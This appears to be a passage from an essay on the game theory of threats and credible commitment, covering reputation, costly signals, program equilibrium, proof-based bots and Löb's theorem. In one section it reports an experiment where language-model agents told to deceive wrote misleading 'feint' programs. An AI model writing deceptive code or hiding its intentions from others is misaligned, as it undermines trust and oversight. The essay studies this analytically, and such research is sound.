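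Two other complications affect threats directly. The first arises when the same threatener keeps coming back and the target is unsure how much the threatener minds a refusal, so both have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson found that each side then keeps holding out for another round, although both will almost certainly lose in the short run. The second is secrecy. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, in which observers see only noisy signals of a player's actions. A player with a good reputation can then get away with an occasional lapse, such as quietly paying a blackmailer, but in the long run the lapses destroy the reputation.

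### What the record is evidence of

These models explain why an agent with a good record may be safe, but they also undermine the record as evidence that the agent is a refuser. Suppose a rival in Kreps and Wilson's example enters by mistake while many towns remain, and the chain fights. The probability that the chain is strong stays at 10%, because a weak chain would have fought too. The fight has a likelihood ratio of one, the same as a bare claim. Rivals stay away at that stage because they expect both kinds of chain to fight.

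In discussing the 1989 theorem, Wolitzky likewise points out that repeating an action convinces others that the player will take it again, but not necessarily that the player is committed to it. The distinction hardly matters to a threatener considering one more routine demand, but it matters a great deal to one whose demand is the last the target will ever face, or is much larger than all the others. A target that would yield to such a demand would also have produced a long run of refusals up to that point.

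### Iran's record of refusal

*Iran and FDT* presents Iran as the closest real example of a state that never gives in, and argues that this has not spared it from sanctions or bombing. One explanation it offers is that each new US administration may persuade itself that Iran will fold, so part of the deterrent effect disappears every four to eight years. If so, Iran's opponents are not learning from all the earlier play, which Levine and Fudenberg's theorem requires them to do. In the threat game, a target could lose up to 300 to each government if its opponents went back to a belief of 20% with every change of government.

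The essay also argues that Iran's opponents have real interests in its nuclear program and its regional allies, so they are not simply blackmailers. Refusal deters only threateners who would lose by following through, so a state that expects to gain from a strike may go ahead even if it is certain the target will refuse. The essay suggests that selective concessions would do better in such a conflict. It adds that Iran's stance looks like an irrational political choice, which makes the country seem more dangerous and tempts others to interfere in its domestic politics.

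The essay's claim that Iran would be better off had it conceded more is a guess, because nobody can observe how many threats it would then have received. If the essay is right about the opponents' short memories and real interests, the reputation theorems don't apply to the case, so it doesn't count against them.

### A signal that only refusers would buy

A record is one kind of costly signal. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the general condition for such signals to work. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not affect productivity, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't acquire it if 2 − *y*\* < 1, and the more productive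 ones do if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

Suppose that a target in the threat game can burn money in front of the threatener. A yielder will burn up to 10 to avoid a threat, and a refuser up to 100. The threatener can therefore tell that anyone who burns 11 is a refuser, and doesn't threaten them. But the refuser has then lost 11, which is more than the 10 a yielder loses by giving in. A longer-lasting signal has the same problem. One that prevented 50 threats would save a yielder 500, so it would have to cost more than 500. If the signal costs both types the same, a refuser can prove itself only by paying more than threateners would have taken from a yielder.

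The refuser needs a signal that costs a yielder more than 10 and costs the refuser much less. A penalty for yielding is an obvious candidate, because a refuser never has to pay it.

### Pledges and deposits

Suppose the target gives a deposit *D* to a third party, who keeps it if the target yields and returns it if no threat comes. A yielder facing a threat would then lose 10 + *D* by yielding and 100 by refusing, so it refuses if *D* is more than 90. The threatener no longer needs to know which kind of target it faces, because both kinds will refuse.

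A smaller deposit works much less well. With *D* = 50, yielders are still willing to yield. If this deposit deterred every threat, all the yielders would post it too, since they would never forfeit it, and the threatener could not tell them from refusers. In one equilibrium with 20% refusers in the population, one yielder in eight posts the deposit and the threatener threatens depositors one time in six. Refusers then lose about 17 on average, compared with zero when the deposit is 91.

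Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, imagines agents who can lower the value they place on an outcome but can never raise it. Such an agent might promise not to pay blackmailers, so that paying would make its life worse, or build a robot that hurts it if it pays. When a demand arrives, the agent would like to cancel the penalty but can't. The protection depends on the agent being unable to cancel and on the threatener believing this. Someone who can build the robot can probably switch it off, just as Schelling's house buyer might have bought his way out of his bet.

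An agent that publicly pledges not to give in to threats puts its credibility at stake. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online analysis of what makes threats work, cites the US policy of never paying ransom to terrorists. It also models a case with the same proportions as the threat game: Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy his $10,000 at a cost to herself of $500. A pledge would change Bob's answer only if breaking it cost him more than $9,000. Whether it would depends on how many people will deal with Bob later, whether they would find out that he paid, and how much they would care. A commenter on Pruss's post also counts guilt, which Bob would feel even if he paid in secret.

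### Anger as a sign of disposition

The economist Robert Frank argued in a 1987 paper, and in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, that emotions can act as penalties of this kind. In one example, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase from a man who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court over it. A calculating owner would let the briefcase go, but an owner with a temper would go to court anyway. A thief who knows the owner has a temper therefore steals from somebody else.

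The thief has to know about the temper beforehand. Frank thought people often can tell, because strong feelings show in the face and voice through muscles most people can't control at will, though he didn't claim the signs were perfect. In his 1987 model, examining other people takes effort. If nearly everyone were honest, nobody would bother to look and cheats would spread, but if cheats were common, looking would be worth the effort and cheats would do badly. The population settles at a mix of honest people and cheats.

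Frank later ran an experiment with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in which strangers talked for half an hour and then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The players predicted better than chance who would cooperate. But when 20% of targets are refusers, deterring a threat takes a likelihood ratio above eight, which is a far higher standard than beating chance. The players also had only small sums at stake. And Frank's argument is about human bodies, whereas a government or a program can issue an angry statement without any feeling that would make it follow through.

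### One encounter with very high stakes

All of these methods work least well when a target faces a single threat that could ruin it. A deposit has to exceed the difference between the harm and the demand, but a state threatened with destruction has little to forfeit that it would not lose anyway. Anger may give way to fear. A reputation takes time to build, and *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games that can end before then, as when a successful currency attack topples a central bank. In the threat game, convincing the threateners may take three refusals. If the threat were carried out each time, with an even chance of destroying the target, only one target in eight would survive all three.

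A target's good record in small cases may be poor evidence of how it will act in large ones. An agent that intends to give way or cheat when the stakes are high has good reason to behave well while they are low. As the stakes grow, it can expect fewer later encounters, because the winner may eliminate everyone else. One reply is that if good conduct at low stakes is such weak evidence, fewer agents will bother to fake it, so those that still behave well are more likely to mean it.

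The reply is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect can be very small. Suppose that refusing small threats costs the target *C* in total and that one demand for 10 is still to come. If *C* is more than 10, no yielder will build the record, so anyone who has it is a refuser. If *C* is less than 10, there is an equilibrium in which one yielder in eight builds it. Refusers are then eight times as likely as yielders to have the record, which puts the threatener exactly at its threshold. For yielders to be indifferent about building the record, the threatener must threaten those who have it with probability 1 − *C*/10. With *C* = 1, a refuser with a record still faces the threat 90% of the time. If the record cost $1,000 and the demand is for $1 million, the probability is 99.9%.

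Partners exchanging promises can avoid some of this by splitting a large exchange into many small steps, so that cheating at any one step gains little. The target of a threat usually can't do this, because the threatener chooses the size of the demand.

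## What changes when agents can read or run each other's source code?

If the target of a threat is a program, it can show the threatener its source code, and the threatener can work out what the program will do without relying on a track record or a pledge. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the 1980s, mostly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the problem is to make a promise believable.

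A program game starts from an ordinary game, called the base game. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code as input and returns an action. If the two players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, their actions are *p*₁(*p*₂) and *p*₂(*p*₁). The pair is a program equilibrium if player 1 cannot gain by submitting some other program *q*,

*u*₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)) ≥ *u*₁(*q*(*p*₂), *p*₂(*q*)) for every *q*,

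and the same holds for player 2. This is Nash equilibrium applied to the choice of programs. But *q* is also the input to *p*₂, so switching programs can change what the other player does. The model assumes that every program halts and that the program each player discloses is the one that acts.

### A program that cooperates only with its copies

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently described a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, names this program CliqueBot and reports that McAfee wrote it as a formula in the language of recursion theory and Howard wrote it in BASIC. A program can't contain a full copy of its own text to compare with the opponent's, because that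 copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Both men instead used quining, in which a program rebuilds its text from a shorter template. Between their two papers, the game theorist Ken Binmore also imagined players exchanging their programs before a game, but still considered it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) arrived at the same program and built a general theory around it. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

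Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects. The most the first player can then get is 0, by defecting too, so neither player gains by switching. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares the programs' text rather than their behavior. If one programmer adds a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 0. Renaming a variable has the same effect. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but any two programmers would then have to anticipate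 each other's programs. CliqueBot therefore makes a promise credible only between players who have already agreed on the exact wording of their programs.

### Which outcomes can readable programs support?

A player's minimax value is the most it can secure when all the others try to keep its payoff low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 0, because nobody can do better than 0 against a defector. Tennenholtz proved that, in games with any number of players, program equilibria can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the players could reach it with independently chosen strategies, including random ones, and each player gets at least its minimax value.

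The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot. Its text contains an agreed strategy for every player and, for each player, the strategies the others will use to punish that player. The program compares every other player's text with its own. If they all match, it plays its part in the agreement. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player. Anyone who submits a different program gets at most the minimax value, so nobody gains by doing so.

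Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. The familiar ones concern repeated games, in which players behave well because others could punish them later. Tennenholtz gets the same effect in a single encounter, where reputation doesn't help.

The theorem allows bad agreements as well as good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only half the time. The first then gets 0.5 on average and the second gets 2.5. Since both payoffs are above 0, some pair of programs produces this outcome in equilibrium. Readable code can make either kind of agreement credible, but it doesn't help the players choose between them.

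The threat game has the same problem. Suppose the target submits a program that refuses, and the threatener submits one that threatens only if the target's program would yield. This is an equilibrium with no threat, and submitting the program commits the target to refusing. But there is also an equilibrium in which the threatener submits a program that always threatens and the target submits one that yields. The threatener's program ignores the target's code, so the target would lose more by refusing.

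In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) extended the idea from programs to commitments in general, such as contracts, advertisements and instructions to an agent. They first had to deal with conditional commitments that don't determine a single outcome. If two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit when two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match the other's action.

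Their solution is to let a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. An advertisement must then list a price for every advertisement the competitor could place. A program that reads source code meets this requirement if it always halts. Bastianello and Ismail's *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) instead lets commitments depend on actions, and gives everyone the worst payoff in the game if the commitments fail to settle on an outcome.

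In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive toward everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, and they settle amicably. Either spouse may also appear without a lawyer, but then the other side can't tell what that spouse intends. A flexible lawyer is aggressive toward an unrepresented spouse, even one who means to cooperate. A program that cooperates only on evidence would treat an agent that keeps its code private the same way.

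The theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers all two-player games and reaches some outcomes that Tennenholtz's doesn't. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight they get 2 each, if both relinquish they get 0, and if only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who relinquishes gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomize independently sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so the best equal result they can achieve is about 3.1 each on average. Kalai and colleagues build the coin toss into the commitments by having each player contribute a random choice. The combination of choices determines who relinquishes, so neither player can bias the result.

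### Running the other program

A program that runs its opponent's code can pass its own source code to the opponent's program and copy the action that program returns. It doesn't need to compare the two texts, so differences in comments and variable names don't matter. It defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates.

A program that decides by running its opponent's code never reaches a decision against a copy of itself, because each run starts another without end. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by using a programming language without loops. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) allowed general programs but reduced the players' payoffs according to how much computation time they used.

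In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simple way to keep programs that run each other from looping forever. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move.

If two such programs have ε = 0.05, the first has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs the second, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately, and so on. Each player's decision takes 1/0.05 = 20 program runs on average and has only a 0.6% chance of taking more than 100. The last run in the chain cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, simulated runs take the place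 of earlier rounds.

ε-grounded FairBot is only approximately unexploitable, because it still cooperates 5% of the time with a program that always defects. It loses 0.05 on average against such a program, which gains 0.15. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the unwanted cooperation to 1% but raises the expected number of runs to 100.

An opponent still does best by always cooperating, as long as ε is below two-thirds. If it cooperates with probability *p*, its average payoff is 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*, which then rises with *p* and reaches 2 when the opponent always cooperates. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the same limit for a version of the game with the same differences between payoffs.

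In other games, running a program once can be too weak a check if the program randomizes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose the sender runs the receiver's program once and sends the money if the program returns $4. A program that keeps everything with probability *g* then earns the receiver (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*) on average. With *g* = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 earned by a program that always returns $4. If the sender instead runs the program twice with independent random inputs and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times, the receiver earns (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*) on average, which is never more than $2.

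A threatener can check a target by running the target's program on the demand it plans to make. If the program doesn't randomize, one run shows whether the target would give in. That run doesn't show how the program would respond to a different demand, but a proof about the code could cover a whole class of demands.

### More than two players

With three players, the runs can multiply faster than they stop. If each ε-grounded program tries to run both of the others, every run that doesn't stop immediately starts two more. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one-half, the whole process finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5% for ε = 0.05.

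Programs that run each other can avoid an endless chain of simulations by fixing its depth in advance. All the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds came before the current one. Each program runs the others with the beginning of the sequence removed, which places them in earlier rounds. In the first round a program runs nothing, so every chain ends. Many of the runs are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected computing time finite. With these programs, any payoffs that the players could reach through a joint lottery are possible in equilibrium, if they give every player strictly more than its minimax value.

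If each program has only its own private random numbers, the programs can't achieve some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have stolen 30 pieces of gold. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does.

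Suppose a pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two each run it separately, with different random numbers, so each detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time, and both hire lawyers together at most 9/16 of the time. The defector earns more than 10 pieces on average even if the other two punish by defecting instead, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by simulation can't reach full cooperation in any equilibrium of this game, as long as they don't refuse to halt as a punishment. Programs that compare text can reach it, because changing even one character reveals a deviation to everyone.

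### Do differently written programs cooperate with each other?

A program that ignores irrelevant differences in wording may still fail to cooperate with one that works by another method. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines ε-grounded FairBot and three other programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which search for formal proofs about their opponents. All four cooperate with each other, but CliqueBot defects against all of them. Every pairing of the four is a program equilibrium under mild conditions. ε-grounded FairBot nearly always does whatever the other program does, so meeting it is much like meeting a copy.

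PrudentBot is a proof-based program designed not to cooperate with programs that cooperate with everybody. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent is sufficiently likely to defect against a program that always defects. ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 defects against such a program 95% of the time. If PrudentBot's threshold is 90%, the two cooperate. If the threshold is 99%, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with it only 5% of the time. So two programs that are both capable of cooperating can still fail to do so because one has a stricter threshold than the other can meet.

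Oesterheld shows that the players don't have to agree on exact code or even a method, but his result applies only to these programs and this game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious fair outcome. In a game with several possible bargains, two programs could analyze each other's code perfectly and still demand different ones.

Simulation has one practical advantage over proof. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but another program can still run the network and check its output.

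### Can language models read and write such programs?

Most work on program games has analyzed programs that people wrote. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can read and write programs for these games.

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. Each of twelve models had to predict from the source code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code. It scored 88.0% after the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84.2% after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The least accurate, Mistral Small, scored 40.2% on the original code, below the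 50% expected from random guessing, but 79.7% when told to reason step by step. Strategies that involve randomness were harder to predict.

These scores are close to what a threatener would need in the earlier example. Suppose a threatener's model correctly identified 88% of refusers and 88% of yielders. A verdict of "refuser" would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, just short of the eight needed when 20% of targets are refusers. Newer models may well do better. But a yielder who wanted to pass as a refuser would try to mislead the model, and the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to mislead a reader.

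In the second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses two points. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The program itself also received the opponent's current code.

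Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximize their score, others to maximize it without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs the agents wrote. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against their opponents' programs and rarely tried to exploit anyone. They also copied their opponents' methods more than the other agents did. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they made significant use of feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. Since these agents were told to deceive, the result shows that the model could write misleading programs but doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

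The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two kinds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

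This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it might seem. The programs analyzed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Tit for tat works because the game is repeated, and it would work just as well if nobody could see the code. We therefore learn little from the experiment about whether language models could use readable code to cooperate in a single encounter, where they would have no past moves to respond to.

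In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write a program in response to another agent's code and revise it using error messages and scores. The two agents took turns, each responding to the other's latest program. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best outcome. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, the results were unstable and got worse in the later steps.

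Lin and colleagues use source code instead of neural networks because another agent would learn little by reading a network's parameters. There may be millions or billions of them, and they can differ greatly between two networks that behave alike. But the tests don't address trust, because the agents share a payoff and have no reason to mislead each other. The language model reads the opponent's program and writes a reply to it beforehand, so the finished programs don't read each other's code. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program that doesn't look at its opponent's code is to defect, so this method could produce cooperation only if the opponent's program based its choice on the code it read.

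## How can a proof about a program replace trust in its word?

Someone who checks a proof about a program's code doesn't have to trust the program's author, and the proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Some programs search for such proofs and act on what they find. The theory of these programs began with work on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Cooperating only on proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analyzed FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. FairBot's proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic is enough because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so "program X cooperates with program Y" becomes a statement about numbers.

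FairBot is an idealization because it considers proofs of every length, while a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) introduces DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which has a budget *k*. It checks whether each text of up to *k* characters is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

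Two steps show that DupocBot is unexploitable:

1. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.
2. The proof system is sound, so whatever it proves is true, and the opponent really does cooperate.

DupocBot therefore never gets −1, whatever its budget and whoever wrote the other program. With a tiny budget, such as ten characters, it is safe but useless, because no proof is that short and it would defect even against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates.

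The second step requires the proof system to be sound, not just consistent, so anyone who relies on the proof is trusting the axioms behind it. Suppose we add to Peano Arithmetic the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system is still consistent if Peano Arithmetic is. An opponent that cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 never cooperates, but the enlarged system proves that it does. A FairBot using that system would therefore cooperate and get −1.

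### Why two DupocBots cooperate

It's much less obvious that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, but it does if the budget is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, which seems to require an infinitely long proof. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

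The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The statement □φ means "there is a proof of φ". Löb's theorem says that if a system containing Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ ("if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true"), then it also proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. Soundness means that this implication is true for every φ, but a system that proved it for every φ would also prove every φ, including the false ones.

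Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots, which may be written differently. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, as anyone can see from the code.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
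3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Line 4 says that a proof of mutual cooperation would bring about mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem then shows that such a proof exists.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if there is a proof of this sentence, then φ". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then "□Ψ → φ" has a proof, since that is what Ψ means. □Ψ also has a proof, because checking a proof is a calculation that the system can reproduce. Together they give a proof of φ. So □Ψ implies □φ, and by assumption □φ implies φ. Therefore, if Ψ has a proof, φ is true. This is Ψ itself, so we have proved Ψ. That makes □Ψ true, and φ follows.

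FairBot doesn't have CliqueBot's problem with comments and variable names, because line 1 depends only on what the programs do. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems, as long as the proof systems have enough in common.

The same reasoning can also produce mutual defection. CupodBot, or "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it. It never defects against a cooperator, which makes it seem more cooperative than DupocBot, but two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. A proof that they both defect would make them both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and a large budget lets them find it.

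Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first become more like DupocBot and less like CupodBot. They imagine two organizations that have inspected each other thoroughly and then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement isn't a contract, and neither side is penalized for ignoring it. It works only if the inspections have shown that each side cooperates once it is sure the other will. Without the inspections, the statement would give neither side a reason to expect cooperation.

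### What a limited budget changes

Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length, so a program with a budget might stop before finding it. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version that covers this case. Let □ₖφ mean "there is a proof of φ of length at most *k*", and let φ[*k*] be a statement about programs with budget *k*. Suppose the system proves that □ₖφ[*k*] → φ[*k*] for all *k* above some threshold. Then there is a second threshold above which φ[*k*] is true and has a proof of length at most *k*. If φ[*k*] is "DupocBot with budget *k* cooperates with its copy", the condition follows directly from the code.

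The self-referential argument now has to include proofs about the lengths of proofs, which makes it longer. But writing down the number *k* takes only about log *k* characters, so the argument grows much more slowly than the budget. Critch and colleagues assumed that the system can verify any proof with another proof at most a constant number of times as long. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that, in a specific proof system, the length of the verifying proof is at most a degree-16 polynomial in the length of the original. This is enough because the argument only verifies proofs that are very short compared with the budget.

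The theorem doesn't specify how large the budget must be, and searching through every text is hopeless in practice, since 100 possible characters allow 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that a version with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer. For idealized programs like FairBot, LaVictoire and colleagues wrote software that efficiently works out the result of a match, but it doesn't calculate what budget a real program would need.

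The result also holds when the opponent's action is uncertain. In a probabilistic version, the program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. With a large budget, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% when *q* is 95%.

### Why PrudentBot needs a second proof

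FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, because many things in the world can be described as a CooperateBot. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in the hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it counts as cooperating. Even so, no one would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

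PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

Peano Arithmetic can prove that some programs, such as DefectBot itself, pass the second test. It can't do so for FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that it doesn't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so this would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore searches for the second proof in PA+1, which is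 Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used Peano Arithmetic for both proofs, it couldn't cooperate with its own copies.

Barasz and colleagues also showed why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third program. Suppose a program of this type bases its choice only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts toward it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, as CooperateBot does. It can't distinguish the two opponents, so it must cooperate with both.

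Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot could exist as a real program with a limited budget. Duclaux and colleagues built one. It defects against CooperateBot as intended, but they couldn't determine whether it cooperates with DupocBot or even with itself. For a program that searches for proofs up to a given length, the only counterpart to PA+1 is a larger budget, but their PrudentBot uses the same budget for both proofs.

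### What a failed search shows

When DupocBot finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, the opponent may still cooperate. For example, Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, which suggests that the two take opposite actions, and DupocBot can't cooperate with a defector. But Critch and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument. Swapping the words in the code doesn't swap them in the proof checker, so a proof about cooperation might be longer than the corresponding proof about defection.

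Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a suitable proof system. Its axioms say that one action is coded as 0 and the other as 1, but not which is which. Swapping the actions therefore turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with a defector, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot defects because it can't find a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. This holds at every budget, but only for proof systems with this symmetry.

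The default matters just as much in the threat game. A threatener can threaten everyone except those who have proved they will refuse, or only those it can prove will yield. If it threatens only on proof, a yielder can protect itself by making its code hard to analyze. If it threatens by default, obscure code doesn't help the yielder, and refusers without proof get threatened too. When 20% of targets are refusers, threatening an unknown target brings the threatener 7 on average, so it will threaten by default. When more than two-thirds are refusers, it will threaten only when it has evidence that the target will yield, so yielders have good reason to keep their code hard to analyze.

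When a proof search with a given budget fails, there is always a proof that it failed, because the search is finite, but that proof can be longer than the budget. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound system can't contain such a proof within the budget, because AntiBot would find it and cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same budget, there would be a proof within the budget that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it.

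This causes trouble whenever one program's action depends on the failure of another's search. CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate too, DupocBot must prove within its budget of *k* that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same budget, fails.

Nobody knows whether such a proof fits. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if it does, the system can prove in about *k* symbols that it contains no contradiction of length up to about *k*. They use the name "bounded consistency problem" for the question of whether a proof that short exists. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving there is no contradiction of length up to *n* takes at least *n*^ε symbols for some positive ε, but Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that shows whether about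 *n* symbols are enough. They settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among the twelve programs they studied, and the other nine depend on this problem.

An agent that wants others to be able to prove that it refuses threats should therefore not make its refusal depend on failing to find a proof. Suppose a program gives in if it can prove that the threatener will follow through, and refuses otherwise. It might refuse every threat it ever receives, but proving this in advance could take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

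### Code that even specialists misread

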